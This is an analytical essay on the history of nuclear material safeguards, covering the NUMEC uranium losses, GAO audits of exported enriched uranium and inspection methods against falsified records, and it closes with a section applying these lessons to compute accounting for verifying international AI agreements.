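In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky (2013) argues that the evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that Israel took the uranium for its nuclear weapons programme. Victor Gilinsky was a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1976, when a senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the commissioners that the CIA believed the same.

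Much of the evidence concerns opportunity. NUMEC's owners had close ties to Israel, and its president, Zalman Shapiro, often met Israeli scientific attachés. The company acted as a commercial agent for Israeli government agencies. It also had a joint venture with Israelis to irradiate fruit, and sent large shipments to Israel under that name when the government did not control such shipments. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the plant, supposedly to discuss small plutonium power sources. NUMEC described one of them, Rafael Eitan, to the AEC as a chemist, but he was a senior intelligence officer who had led the team that captured Adolf Eichmann in Argentina.

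The visit is hard to explain innocently. However, it took place three years after the plant's uranium shortage was discovered, so it cannot show how the missing uranium left.

The CIA reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium in Israel around 1968 that matched the output of the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Portsmouth enriched uranium further than any other plant in the world, and NUMEC processed some of it. This would be the strongest evidence if the reports are accurate, but the underlying documents are still secret. A match would also trace the uranium only to Portsmouth, which had customers other than NUMEC's Apollo plant.

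Gilinsky also uses the plant's material accounts as evidence. The plant lost more than 2 percent of the highly enriched uranium that passed through it up to 1968, but less than 0.2 percent over the next ten years, mostly under new owners. A thief's departure could explain the drop, but so could cleaner work and better measurement.

When a later owner dismantled the plant, workers recovered 95 kilograms of U-235 from the equipment and structure and estimated that another 31 remained in the concrete. People who doubt the theft often cite this recovery. Gilinsky replies that the plant may already have written some of this off as known losses, and that the total MUF by 1978 was 463 kilograms, which leaves 337 unexplained. His reply is reasonable, but the total is uncertain. The same article cites an Energy Department report that gives 269 kilograms up to 1968 and 76 from then until 1978, a total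 of only 345. Depending on which total is right, the building held between a quarter and a little over a third of the missing uranium.

The AEC's failure to find evidence of theft should not count for much, because nobody had looked very hard. NUMEC told the AEC in 1965 that diversion could be discounted with reasonable certainty. According to Gilinsky, the AEC lawyer in charge of questioning NUMEC's employees made sure that the team took no written statements. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi told President Ford that the FBI had never investigated the missing uranium, because the AEC had told the bureau that poor accounting was the likely cause. The FBI then interviewed former employees, some of whom described suspicious loading at night, but nobody was ever charged.

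The material accounts are compatible with either processing losses or theft. The plant could not measure its losses in dust and scrap to within tens of kilograms, so all of the unaccounted-for uranium could have been lost that way, but the same uncertainty would have made theft hard to detect. The case for theft has to rest on the intelligence evidence, most of which the public cannot examine.

### Why a domestic plant mattered for reports from abroad

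Apollo was an American company with an American licence, not a facility under bilateral safeguards, and the AEC could send people there at any time. AEC staff examined its accounts in almost every year from 1960 to 1966 but could not say what had happened to the uranium, even though they had far more to work with than a foreign government's report would have given them.

In 1961 the AEC told NUMEC that its nuclear material accounting met requirements, but a longer survey the next year found that the plant had taken no physical inventory for fourteen months and could not tell which processes were losing uranium. The AEC repeatedly found serious weaknesses in detailed surveys but praised the company's progress after short visits. An inspector who spent a day or two at a foreign plant could have been reassured just as easily.

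Comparing shipping records, the AEC's strongest check on foreign accounts, would not have revealed the problem either, because the confusion was all inside NUMEC's plant. NUMEC maintained that it had kept good records of the uranium entering and leaving, and the AEC had said much the same in 1963.

Before a foreign inspection, AEC staff compared reported losses with past experience, but this would have helped little. GAO found that the AEC had no standards for judging whether a contractor's losses were reasonable. A Westinghouse official said no existing process was comparable to the one at Apollo. A foreign plant using a new process could have given the same explanation as NUMEC, and the AEC would have been no better able to test it.

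These problems applied much less to research reactors, where the AEC did most of its foreign inspection work, than to the plants that made or reprocessed their fuel.

At home, the AEC began to give up its policy of relying on the value of the uranium and the threat of prison. From April 1966 its survey teams had to work out what had caused a company's losses and whether they were significant, whereas before they had mainly checked that the company reported them correctly. The rule approved in January 1967 introduced annual inventories and required companies to submit written accounting procedures to the AEC. GAO thought the AEC could also have stationed inspectors at Apollo. Misunderstandings continued. In the autumn of 1966 NUMEC left about 590 filters and other items out of its inventory because it thought the AEC was going to measure them all, when the AEC had only meant to spot-check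 them.

The AEC had also asked an outside panel under Ralph Lumb, a specialist in nuclear materials management, to review its safeguards. In its March 1967 report, the panel advised the AEC to plan for theft by criminals and terrorists as well as diversion by governments. A terrorist group would not care what the uranium cost, and might not care about prison, so the advice undermined both assumptions behind the 1955 policy. Later that year the AEC set up new safeguards offices.

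### From Washington to Vienna

While the AEC tightened its rules at home, it was giving up most of its direct oversight of American uranium abroad. In 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first of a series of three-way agreements. The two governments notified the IAEA of the material they transferred, and the agency kept an inventory of it, received the accounting reports and sent inspectors. The United States suspended its own safeguards rights while the agency did this work. From 1970 the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it.

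The IAEA was better placed than the AEC to detect diversion by a country with several suppliers, because it could see the country's whole stock. But the United States could not use the IAEA's accounts to learn what had become of American uranium, because the agency does not sort material by supplier. The agency also treats countries' reports as confidential and does not give its members the results of inspections in a particular country unless the parties agree, so an American official could not simply ask it for a foreign plant's MUF.

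Washington still received some information. While the United States leased uranium, until 1974, the recipients routinely reported burnup, and American staff entered it in the central records. A foreign operator that wanted 5 kilograms or more of highly enriched uranium had to say how much American uranium it already had. Most countries needed American consent to reprocess the fuel or send it to another country.

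American plants could measure the fuel that came back, but much less came back than the early leases would suggest. GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) cites Energy Department records showing that only about 7 percent of the highly enriched uranium exported since 1954 had returned as spent fuel. High shipping costs and a minimum charge for accepting the fuel may have discouraged some countries. So for most of the uranium, the United States did not get the final measurement that AEC staff had regarded as the best check on a research reactor.

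### The audit of 1982

Congress broke up the AEC in the mid-1970s and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and what became the Department of Energy. By 1982, the United States had exported more than 16,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for research and test reactors in 43 countries. The department recorded these exports in a central computer database. Senator Gary Hart asked GAO how well the United States could track them.

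The database dated from 1968. For earlier exports, staff had entered only a total taken from paper records. When the department tried to reconstruct the individual shipments, it found loose sheets with little information, and some documents were missing. The database recorded where the United States had first sent the uranium, and the entry did not change if a country then moved it to another site. Within the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), which the United States treated as one partner, the uranium could cross a border without notice to Washington.

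GAO waited a month for a printout it had requested, which contained impossible enrichment percentages and negative quantities that officials could not explain. The printout also showed that the United States had supplied about 13,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, after subtracting returns, to countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA said it had only about 11,000 kilograms under safeguards in those countries, from all suppliers. Since the agency was supposed to be safeguarding all the American uranium and some from elsewhere, its figure should have been larger.

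Energy Department officials could not explain the difference. Much of it was probably uranium that reactors had used up. The department no longer adjusted the database for this burnup, and an official at Argonne National Laboratory told GAO that it could average 50 percent over the life of the fuel. If reactors had consumed an average of 15 percent of the 13,000 kilograms, burnup would account for nearly all of the 2,000-kilogram gap. But uranium from other suppliers makes the real gap larger by an unknown amount, and nobody had calculated whether burnup was enough to explain it.

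The figures for returned fuel were wrong too. After GAO pointed out discrepancies, staff at the Savannah River plant reviewed more than 2,000 transactions. They found shipments missing from one set of records or the other, and other materials wrongly listed as highly enriched uranium. In some cases, the plant had measured the returned fuel, but the central US database still contained the shipper's less accurate estimate.

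The government also had useful figures at Argonne, which collected data on foreign operators' current stocks to judge their requests for more fuel. The central database's staff had never asked for these figures, and officials in each programme knew little about the other. The government maintained four separate systems with information on exported highly enriched uranium, none of which had complete information.

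The Energy Department agreed to look into combining the systems but objected that the database had never been meant to track uranium inside another country. Doing so, it said, would require a series of new reports, which most partners might resent, and the IAEA and EURATOM already checked that nobody diverted the material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added that no American agency was responsible for tracking it.

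Relying on the IAEA was reasonable in principle, but the agency was short of inspectors. The State Department said that the agency had carried out only about half of its estimated routine inspection effort in 1981. GAO found that in a typical year the agency did not visit some research reactors, including a few with enough fresh highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department thought the agency was right to concentrate on plants that handled material in bulk, where large diversions were harder to detect. That was a good argument about priorities, but it meant that neither the US government nor the IAEA had recently checked some of the exported uranium.

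In December 1994, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the database still did not contain enough information to track everything the United States had supplied. The department was building a replacement, but GAO expected the new one to have many of the same limitations, because the agreements for cooperation did not require other countries to report the missing data.

### 1,160 kilograms out of 17,500

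In 1992 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report within 90 days where all the exported highly enriched uranium was and how its holders had used it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) examined the result and reported that American agencies had been able to verify the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms abroad in January 1993, or less than 7 percent.

The commission had compared its estimates with those of the countries and organisations that held the uranium. The estimates agreed in 22 cases and disagreed in 6. In the other 8, the country or organisation did not reply in time. The 22 matching cases covered very little of the uranium, so the large holdings must have been among the disagreements and late replies. The commission said in 1993 that it was working to resolve the disagreements. GAO found no sign that anyone had published a further result or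 repeated the exercise in the next eighteen years.

Energy Department officials had a fair idea where most of the 16,340 kilograms of uranium was, so the figure should not be read as an amount of missing uranium. They told GAO that more than 10,000 kilograms was in fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and that they considered this fuel adequately protected. They said about 2,000 kilograms more, mainly in EURATOM countries, was either adequately protected or still in use. But they did not have a list of facilities and quantities that the holders had confirmed.

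The law did not require such a list, and most agreements did not require regular reports, but nearly all the agreements in force in 2011 let the United States request an inventory or have the IAEA supply one. American officials made little use of this right. They compared balances every year with only five partners and got figures for individual facilities from only one of them. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for EURATOM, which then covered 27 countries, was a single page.

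This was partly a matter of policy. In 2002 the Energy Department's inspector general found that the department did not know the location or condition of sealed sources that it and its predecessors had provided to other countries from the 1950s to the 1970s (Government Executive, *Energy officials can't account for plutonium loaned abroad*, 2002). Sealed sources are small packages of radioactive or nuclear material, generally used to calibrate instruments. A senior official replied that knowing where they were would be a good idea, but "it is not the current policy of the U.S. government".

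In 2011 GAO recommended a baseline inventory of weapon-usable material and annual facility-by-facility comparisons with every partner. The Departments of Energy and State and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally disagreed. They called comprehensive tracking impractical and unwarranted, and pointed again to IAEA safeguards. They also worried about reciprocity. Australia, for example, would have had to report on a few facilities with American material, and the United States on hundreds with Australian material.

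Australia's practice suggests that the task is feasible for a willing supplier, even a large one. Every year it compares accounts with each country that holds its nuclear material and reports the results to its parliament. It had about 13 percent of the world's uranium exports at the time. GAO also noted that the American agencies had called GAO's proposals costly without analysing the cost, and that the database's operators said it could already hold the information.

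The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. If the concern is that a government might divert material to weapons, IAEA inspections are much more useful than an American list of who received what in 1965. But the United States also had its own rights, such as approving reprocessing and transfers to third countries. GAO pointed out that without an inventory, the United States could not tell whether its partners were respecting those rights. It also could not easily decide which sites to visit to check the guards and fences, which IAEA safeguards do not cover.

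The agencies did not change their position, and GAO found in a later review that they had still not completed an inventory of American plutonium overseas. In September 2015 GAO reported that 11 foreign sites holding over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium had gone more than twenty years without a security visit by American teams (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). The Energy Department blamed technical concerns and political challenges, including access to the sites.

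## Falsified records and the checks against them

Most of the gaps described so far came from careless or missing records. A government that wanted to divert material could also forge them. AEC staff considered this in "Technical Basis and Background of Safeguards", their February 1965 paper in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inside one country, the government wants its nuclear material kept to authorised uses, and it can presume that managers and nearly all staff will follow its policy.
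2. Any diversion there is therefore likely to be small and the work of one person or a few.
3. Safeguards on another country's material must allow for a diversion by the government itself, with the help of the managers and everyone who works at the plant.
4. Such a government could keep false records, and would presumably have to, because true ones would reveal the diversion.
5. Records that stay within one country are therefore mainly a guide to where inspectors should look.

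Ordinary bookkeeping relies on people checking one another. At an American plant, one person might weigh a can of uranium, another store it and a third enter it in the ledger, so a thief among them had to deceive or recruit the other two. This check fails when the suspect is the director, who can tell all three what to write so that their figures agree whether or not the uranium is there.

The fourth step is weaker than AEC staff made it sound. A government that diverts less material than the measurement error may not need to falsify any records, and one that misuses a reactor can still keep accurate fuel records. Forged records can also help an inspector. If an entry places a numbered fuel element in a particular pond, someone can check whether it is there, and a government that invents many entries has to keep them consistent.

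### Removing declared fuel

If a government removes a fuel element from a reactor's store, its books will list one more element than the store holds. The government can keep listing the element as present, write it off, or put a dummy in its place.

South Korea filed two false reports about the same small uranium assembly in the early 1980s, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The assembly held about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, which contains less U-235 than natural uranium. In July 1981 a state research institute sent it to its research reactor in Seoul, and South Korea correctly reported the transfer and the irradiation. In April and May 1982 scientists dissolved the assembly in a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material by remote control, and tried to separate the plutonium. The inventory listing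 of 31 May still placed the assembly in the reactor core. In September 1983 South Korea wrote it off as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

That last entry contradicted South Korea's own earlier report, so a careful reader of the file could have questioned it. The IAEA instead learned of the experiment through samples from the hot cells, in which it found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in November 1997. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but did so in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first.

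The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's figure for one bomb. The case does not fit the AEC's division between a few thieves and a dishonest government. South Korean authorities said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge or authorisation. Even if that is true, the country's official reports were false, and an auditor in Vienna would have seen the same figures if ministers had ordered the experiment.

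### Irradiating undeclared uranium

The AEC's "diversion of neutrons" is harder to find in the books. Take the research reactor in the earlier example, with twenty fuel elements and a thermal power of 1 megawatt. Suppose the operator secretly places some natural uranium, called a target, beside the core. At the end of the year the staff still count twenty elements, the power log is honest, the book inventory is still 3.75 kilograms of U-235 and the MUF is still zero. (A chip operator could similarly run an unlisted job on declared chips.)

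The reactor's power limits how much plutonium the operator can make. Each fission releases between two and three neutrons on average. One has to cause the next fission, and a target can absorb some of the rest. A megawatt-day of heat comes from splitting about 1.05 grams of U-235, so if the target absorbed one neutron from every fission, it would gain about 1.07 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Even on this generous assumption, the 1-megawatt reactor would make only about 0.2 kilograms in its 200 days, while a 25-megawatt reactor running continuously would make nearly 10 kilograms a year.

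The IAEA's threshold is consistent with this arithmetic. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, in *Safeguards at research reactors*, cite studies showing that a reactor below about 25 megawatts cannot make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year. The IAEA therefore checked larger research reactors for secret production, and about ten of those under its safeguards in 1996 were large enough. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm acknowledged that assurance was harder to give for much smaller amounts, such as 2 kilograms a year or less. At 2 kilograms a year, a government would need four years to collect enough for a bomb.

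A state can produce its own uranium for a target. South Korean laboratories made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it, though the IAEA did not find that anyone had put it in a reactor.

A large target would still leave some traces. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, point out that such a target absorbs neutrons the core could have used, so the operator has to refuel sooner. It also needs space and cooling. One IAEA check at large research reactors compares the fresh fuel used and the burnup of the spent fuel with the reactor's design and declared operation. This probably works best at a reactor with a steady routine. Many research reactors change their schedule to suit the experiments, which gives an operator an innocent explanation for unusual fuel use.

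Reid and colleagues list seven countries whose failures to meet safeguards requirements at research reactors or related facilities were serious enough for the IAEA's staff to report them to its board. Iraq, for example, irradiated and reprocessed undeclared natural uranium fuel, and Iran and Libya irradiated undeclared uranium for research on extracting plutonium. The cases came to light through voluntary disclosures, leads from third parties, inspections under a Security Council mandate, environmental samples and published information, but not through audits of the accounts. That is discouraging, though the quantities were far below those the accounts were meant to detect, and the list includes only cases that were discovered.

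### Records in a second country

A recipient government cannot alter its supplier's records, but those records cover only the transfer. They could not have exposed the false entries in Seoul, because the institute had made the assembly in South Korea.

One supplier's ledger also leaves out other suppliers' sales. Officials at the London talks of 1959 faced this problem when they discussed letting countries buy small amounts of natural uranium for research without safeguards. A government could buy a little from each supplier until it had enough for a reactor. The summary of the talks, *Safeguards Nuclear Exports* (1959), describes two ways to prevent this.

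Canada and the United States favoured a ration that would limit each buying country to 10 short tons of uranium in total, with each of the eight potential suppliers allowed to sell it up to an eighth of that. The alternative was a central register, which a supplier would notify before signing a contract for a first sale of up to 5 short tons. The other suppliers would be kept informed through the register so that the total never exceeded 7. The officials took 7 short tons to be the smallest load of fuel for a natural uranium reactor. By that measure the ration was too generous, since a country that bought its full share from all eight suppliers would have 3 tons more than it needed to fuel a reactor.

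The register would have combined separate ledgers into one account of a country's imports, if every seller took part. The Canadian Government had similarly written in 1958 that producing countries would have to collaborate closely to keep strict accounts and prevent deception. Neither scheme would have covered uranium that a country mined itself.

### Checks along the fuel cycle

AEC staff thought the need for controls at every step of the fuel cycle was probably the central fact of safeguards. People can divert material at any step, and each step's figures help check the steps before and after it. If a fuel plant keeps 10 grams of U-235 from every 200-gram element but certifies the full amount, the reactor's staff will count the right number of elements and notice nothing. The reprocessing plant should later find less U-235 than expected from the reactor's records.

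Inspectors can make such comparisons with the U-235 left in used fuel as well as with its U-236. Suppose a fuel plant certifies that the uranium in a batch of fuel is 3 percent U-235. The reactor burns it down to 1 percent, but the government understates the reactor's output by a fifth to hide some of the plutonium. At the reported output, the fuel should still be roughly 1.25 percent U-235. A mass spectrometer can easily distinguish 1 percent from 1.25, so the government would also have to change the fuel plant's certificate to about 2.4 percent, which it cannot do if the plant is in another country.

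The Canadians had proposed checks of this kind in 1958, comparing the isotopes in the uranium and plutonium with the irradiation the operator reported. Engineers at Hanford, the US government's plutonium production site, had used similar relationships to check both laboratory results and calculated fuel compositions, according to *The Safeguards Value of Isotopic Correlations*. *Minor Isotope Safeguard Techniques Applied to Fuel Reprocessing* (Christensen, 1970) describes a test on two cores from the Yankee reactor, using samples taken during reprocessing. *Uranium-235 Depletion as a Potential Independent Cross-Check of the Plutonium Content* also uses Yankee measurements. It relates the drop in U-235 between fabrication and the end of irradiation to the amount of plutonium in the fuel, so an inspector could estimate the plutonium and compare the estimate with the reprocessing plant's figure.

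Isotopic checks are hard to defeat because a government falsifying its records has to make several plants' figures agree with the physics and with one another. But if it controls all the plants and its own staff take the samples, it can substitute a sample that matches the false records. The checks also reveal little about a small target that the operator irradiated beside the fuel and dissolved elsewhere, because the declared fuel would look much as it should.

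For reactors that run on natural or slightly enriched uranium, AEC staff saw the main problem as making sure that everything irradiated in the reactor, whatever its origin, went to a reprocessing plant under control. The Canadians thought the most effective way to prevent diversion was for an international body to own the reprocessing and enrichment plants and have a small staff of inspectors look for secret ones. They did not expect governments to agree, because the three most advanced nuclear powers would probably refuse such a system for themselves and national pride would lead others to refuse it too. They also warned that a government could build a reprocessing plant much more cheaply than an enrichment plant, and perhaps in secret.

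### Seals and surprise visits

A seal can protect against both kinds of diversion. At a reactor whose core sits under a heavy lid, an intact seal on the lid shows that nobody has lifted it since the last inspection. If the lid is the only way in, the inspector can then tell, without reading the operator's records, that nobody has taken fuel out or put a target in.

The operator has to break the seal to refuel, so an inspector needs to be there. A seal on the lid would not help much at some power reactors, which have machines that change the fuel while the reactor is running. Reid and colleagues note that researchers use many of the openings in research reactors so often that the IAEA cannot keep them sealed, and some of these openings give easy access for irradiating a target.

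Surprise visits partly close this gap. By April 1965 the IAEA had inspected the Yankee plant three times, twice without notice. On the latest visit, a lone Argentinian inspector arrived unannounced one morning. AEC inspectors usually gave notice of their visits abroad, often enough for an operator to remove a target and tidy up.

The South Korean irradiation lasted 82 days. One inspection on a random day of the year would have had about a 22 percent chance of falling within a period that long. With three such inspections, the chance of at least one falling within it would have been about 53 percent. The inspector would still have had to notice something wrong. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm expected unannounced inspections to give some assurance about the whole interval since the previous visit. An operator who expected one announced inspection a year, however, might stop the undeclared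 work before the inspector arrived.

Reid and colleagues suggest combining such visits with "mailbox" declarations. Each day the operator would record the next day's plans and the previous day's work in a system that only the IAEA could read. The operator could still make false entries but could not change them after learning that an inspector was coming.

Environmental sampling, which uncovered the Seoul experiment, works because it is hard to clean up completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the wipes to a laboratory. The results can show that somebody handled irradiated uranium in a room, but not how much or for what purpose. An operator could say that staff had cut up one fuel rod to examine it, and the traces might look the same as those from reprocessing a larger amount.

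### Instruments the operator cannot alter

With a reliable measure of the heat a reactor had produced, inspectors could calculate how much plutonium should reach the reprocessing plant and would have less need to watch the reactor itself. AEC staff saw two problems with relying on power meters for this. Power readings do not convert precisely into plutonium, and the instruments belonged to the operator, who could deliberately make them read wrongly. For example, a flowmeter set to read 20 percent low would hide a fifth of the heat.

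A tamper-proof meter would solve only the second problem. Heat indicates how many atoms have split, but the amount of plutonium depends on how many neutrons uranium-238 has absorbed and how much of the plutonium has since split. A secret target makes the calculation even less reliable, because the reactor then makes more plutonium for the same heat.

Work up to 1965 had shown that even making instruments tamper-proof was not easy. The IAEA now has power monitors that measure a research reactor's coolant flow and heat to calculate how much plutonium the reactor produces. Reid and colleagues say these monitors operate at a limited number of high-power research reactors. They are useful because many research reactors can run above their official power and many do not normally run around the clock, so an operator could secretly run one at higher power or for longer.

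Reid and colleagues also describe putting small pieces of hafnium in the core. Hafnium changes as it absorbs neutrons, so a laboratory can later work out the total neutron exposure at that spot. An operator cannot reverse the change but could try to swap the piece for another. For this reason, the team would also like cameras and tamper-indicating devices. They expect the method to be expensive and suggest keeping it for reactors of special concern.

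AEC staff were more hopeful about instruments for simpler tasks, such as detecting whether anyone had opened a reactor. These instruments do not need to measure plutonium, so the inaccuracy of estimating it from reactor power does not affect them.

### Showing that nothing was removed

AEC staff pointed out that a safeguards inspector, unlike a country managing its own nuclear material, only has to find out whether any material has gone to an unauthorised use. An inspector who is sure that none has does not need to know exactly how much is left.

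If a storeroom holds 100 kilograms of U-235 in cans and inspectors can measure the total only to within 2 percent, they could weigh and sample every can each year and still not rule out the loss of a kilogram. An intact seal on the only door would rule out that loss without any weighing, as long as nobody could copy the seal or get in through the wall.

AEC staff applied the same reasoning to reactors. If inspectors could be certain that all irradiated material went to a controlled reprocessing plant, they would not need to know the reactor's power or its plutonium production. The staff wanted as many cross-checks as possible because inspectors might not have that certainty. They doubted that any system could guarantee detection, perhaps even one in which the controlling authority ran the plant itself.

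The Office of Technology Assessment agreed in 1995 that seals, cameras and design checks make safeguards more effective than the measurements alone would suggest, but found their contribution very hard to quantify. An inspector can calculate the chance that a material balance will miss the loss of 1 kilogram, but nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a government has found a way around a seal. These measures are also much harder to use at a working fuel plant, where people move powder, scrap and finished elements in and out every day, so inspectors there still have to measure the material and close the material balance.

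## What compute accounting measures and how accurately

A seal on a rack of computers can show that nobody has removed the AI chips inside, but not what the chips have been computing. To find that out, an outsider needs an account of the work the chips have done.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines compute accounting as two steps. A verifier first establishes how much computation an operator's AI chips performed, then checks whether the operator's declared uses explain a high fraction of it. If they do, the operator cannot have done anything very large in secret with those chips. Earlier writers used the term more narrowly, for estimating how much computation a customer had used on a particular cluster (a group of chips wired together to share work), without comparing the estimate with declared uses.

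According to Baker and colleagues, chips are better suited to accounting than an AI developer's other inputs because they are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and cooling water has many other uses.

### An inventory of chips and an account of their use

An inventory lists how many chips of each type an operator has, with their serial numbers and locations, while an account of use records how much work the chips did over a period. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that a limit on computing can apply to either the total number of operations or the speed in operations per second. An inventory can establish the speed an operator has available, but the total also depends on how long and how hard the chips ran.

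The inventory is the easier of the two, since inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, as AEC inspectors did with fuel elements. It can still be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that American export records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. The Energy Department's uranium database had the same weakness in 1982.

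Avellar and Grunewald also describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that were already gone. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment works, much as AEC inspectors checked that used fuel elements were not dummies.

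### The balance and its terms

The balance for an account of use is short:

Total computation performed = declared uses + unexplained remainder

The declared uses come from the operator's usage log, which records what work ran, on which chips and for how long. The total must come from a separate source, because an operator who supplies both figures can make the remainder zero by definition, as NUMEC proposed to do with the uranium in its air filters.

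The remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF) in a nuclear account. It contains any undeclared work plus the errors in the other two terms, so an auditor has to know how large those errors could be.

Computation comes in arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Laws usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations on numbers that can have a fractional part. For chips of one type:

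Operations = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed × utilization

Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, so the first two terms are fairly easy to establish. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the other two.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and it depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 19.5 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers, 32 times as many. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may therefore double the count without buying more chips.

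Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. They lose time waiting for data from memory, or for one calculation to finish before the next can start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for training language models. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across all kinds of AI work.

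Utilization can also be defined in two ways. During training, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Hardware utilization includes these repeated calculations, while model utilization excludes them. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave the repeats out of their reports. An auditor who compared such a report with the total operations the chips performed would find a gap even if the company had reported honestly.

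### Estimating the total

The simplest method is to count chip-hours and assume a utilization rate. In a version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed and compares that with the number the operator used.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A verifier who assumes 50 percent utilization will expect the run to take about 27.8 million chip-hours. If the developer is honest but achieved only 40 percent utilization, the run will have taken about 34.7 million, and nearly 7 million chip-hours, a fifth of those used, will look unexplained.

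The verifier could avoid this false alarm by assuming 40 percent, but then a developer who secretly reached 50 percent could finish the declared run early and use the remaining 7 million chip-hours for another 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues would rather assume a high figure and, if necessary, help honest operators reach it. That seems better for security, though a company may not welcome a foreign inspector's advice on running its chips.

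Every operation uses energy, and a verifier can measure power draw with its own meter, but some operations use far more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the most energy-intensive operations tested on an A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. An operator could do the declared work with less energy, use the savings for hidden work, and still show an ordinary total on the meter.

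Kimpson and colleagues calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a ratio to the work the chip could do in the same time at its declared precision. In the worst case, the ratio was 1.16. The declared work then takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the power reading cannot rule out hidden work filling the remaining 58 percent. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers and run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work.

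The 1.16 is an upper bound that a real operator might not be able to reach. A schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy still hid at least 0.41. Extra restrictions, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work, lowered the bound to 0.059 at best.

Power use indicates the kind of computing work better than the amount. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, could tell training from other work on a single chip with 97 percent accuracy, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a chip's current to check declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The disagreement is probably about how detailed the power data is. Gargiulo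 and Kulp used rapid fluctuations in one chip's power, which would not appear on a data centre's electricity bill.

The operator's own logs should give the most accurate total, because they can include the utilization the chips actually achieved. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track utilization carefully, given what the chips cost. The logs are also the easiest source for the operator to falsify.

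For training runs, there is a second calculation that does not need the utilization. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

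One example in the Commission's guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

Erben and colleagues tested this formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. This is encouraging, but both calculations rely on Meta's figures for the model and its training text, so an error in those figures would affect both. Estimates from chip-hours, which are more independent, usually agree with the formula to within a factor of two, at least when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, which would leave room for a great deal of misreporting.

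### An illustrative balance for two clusters

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how much computing an operator has. A convenient yardstick is 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the AI Act's strictest duties apply to a model. Suppose one operator runs a cluster of 10,000 chips for a year and another runs a cluster of 100,000. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and both clusters average 40 percent of their peak speed.

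| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations in a year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Remainder of 5 percent | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Remainder compared with 10²⁵ | 0.6 times | 6 times |
| Time the whole cluster needs for 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| Share of the year's total that equals 10²⁵ | 8% | 0.8% |

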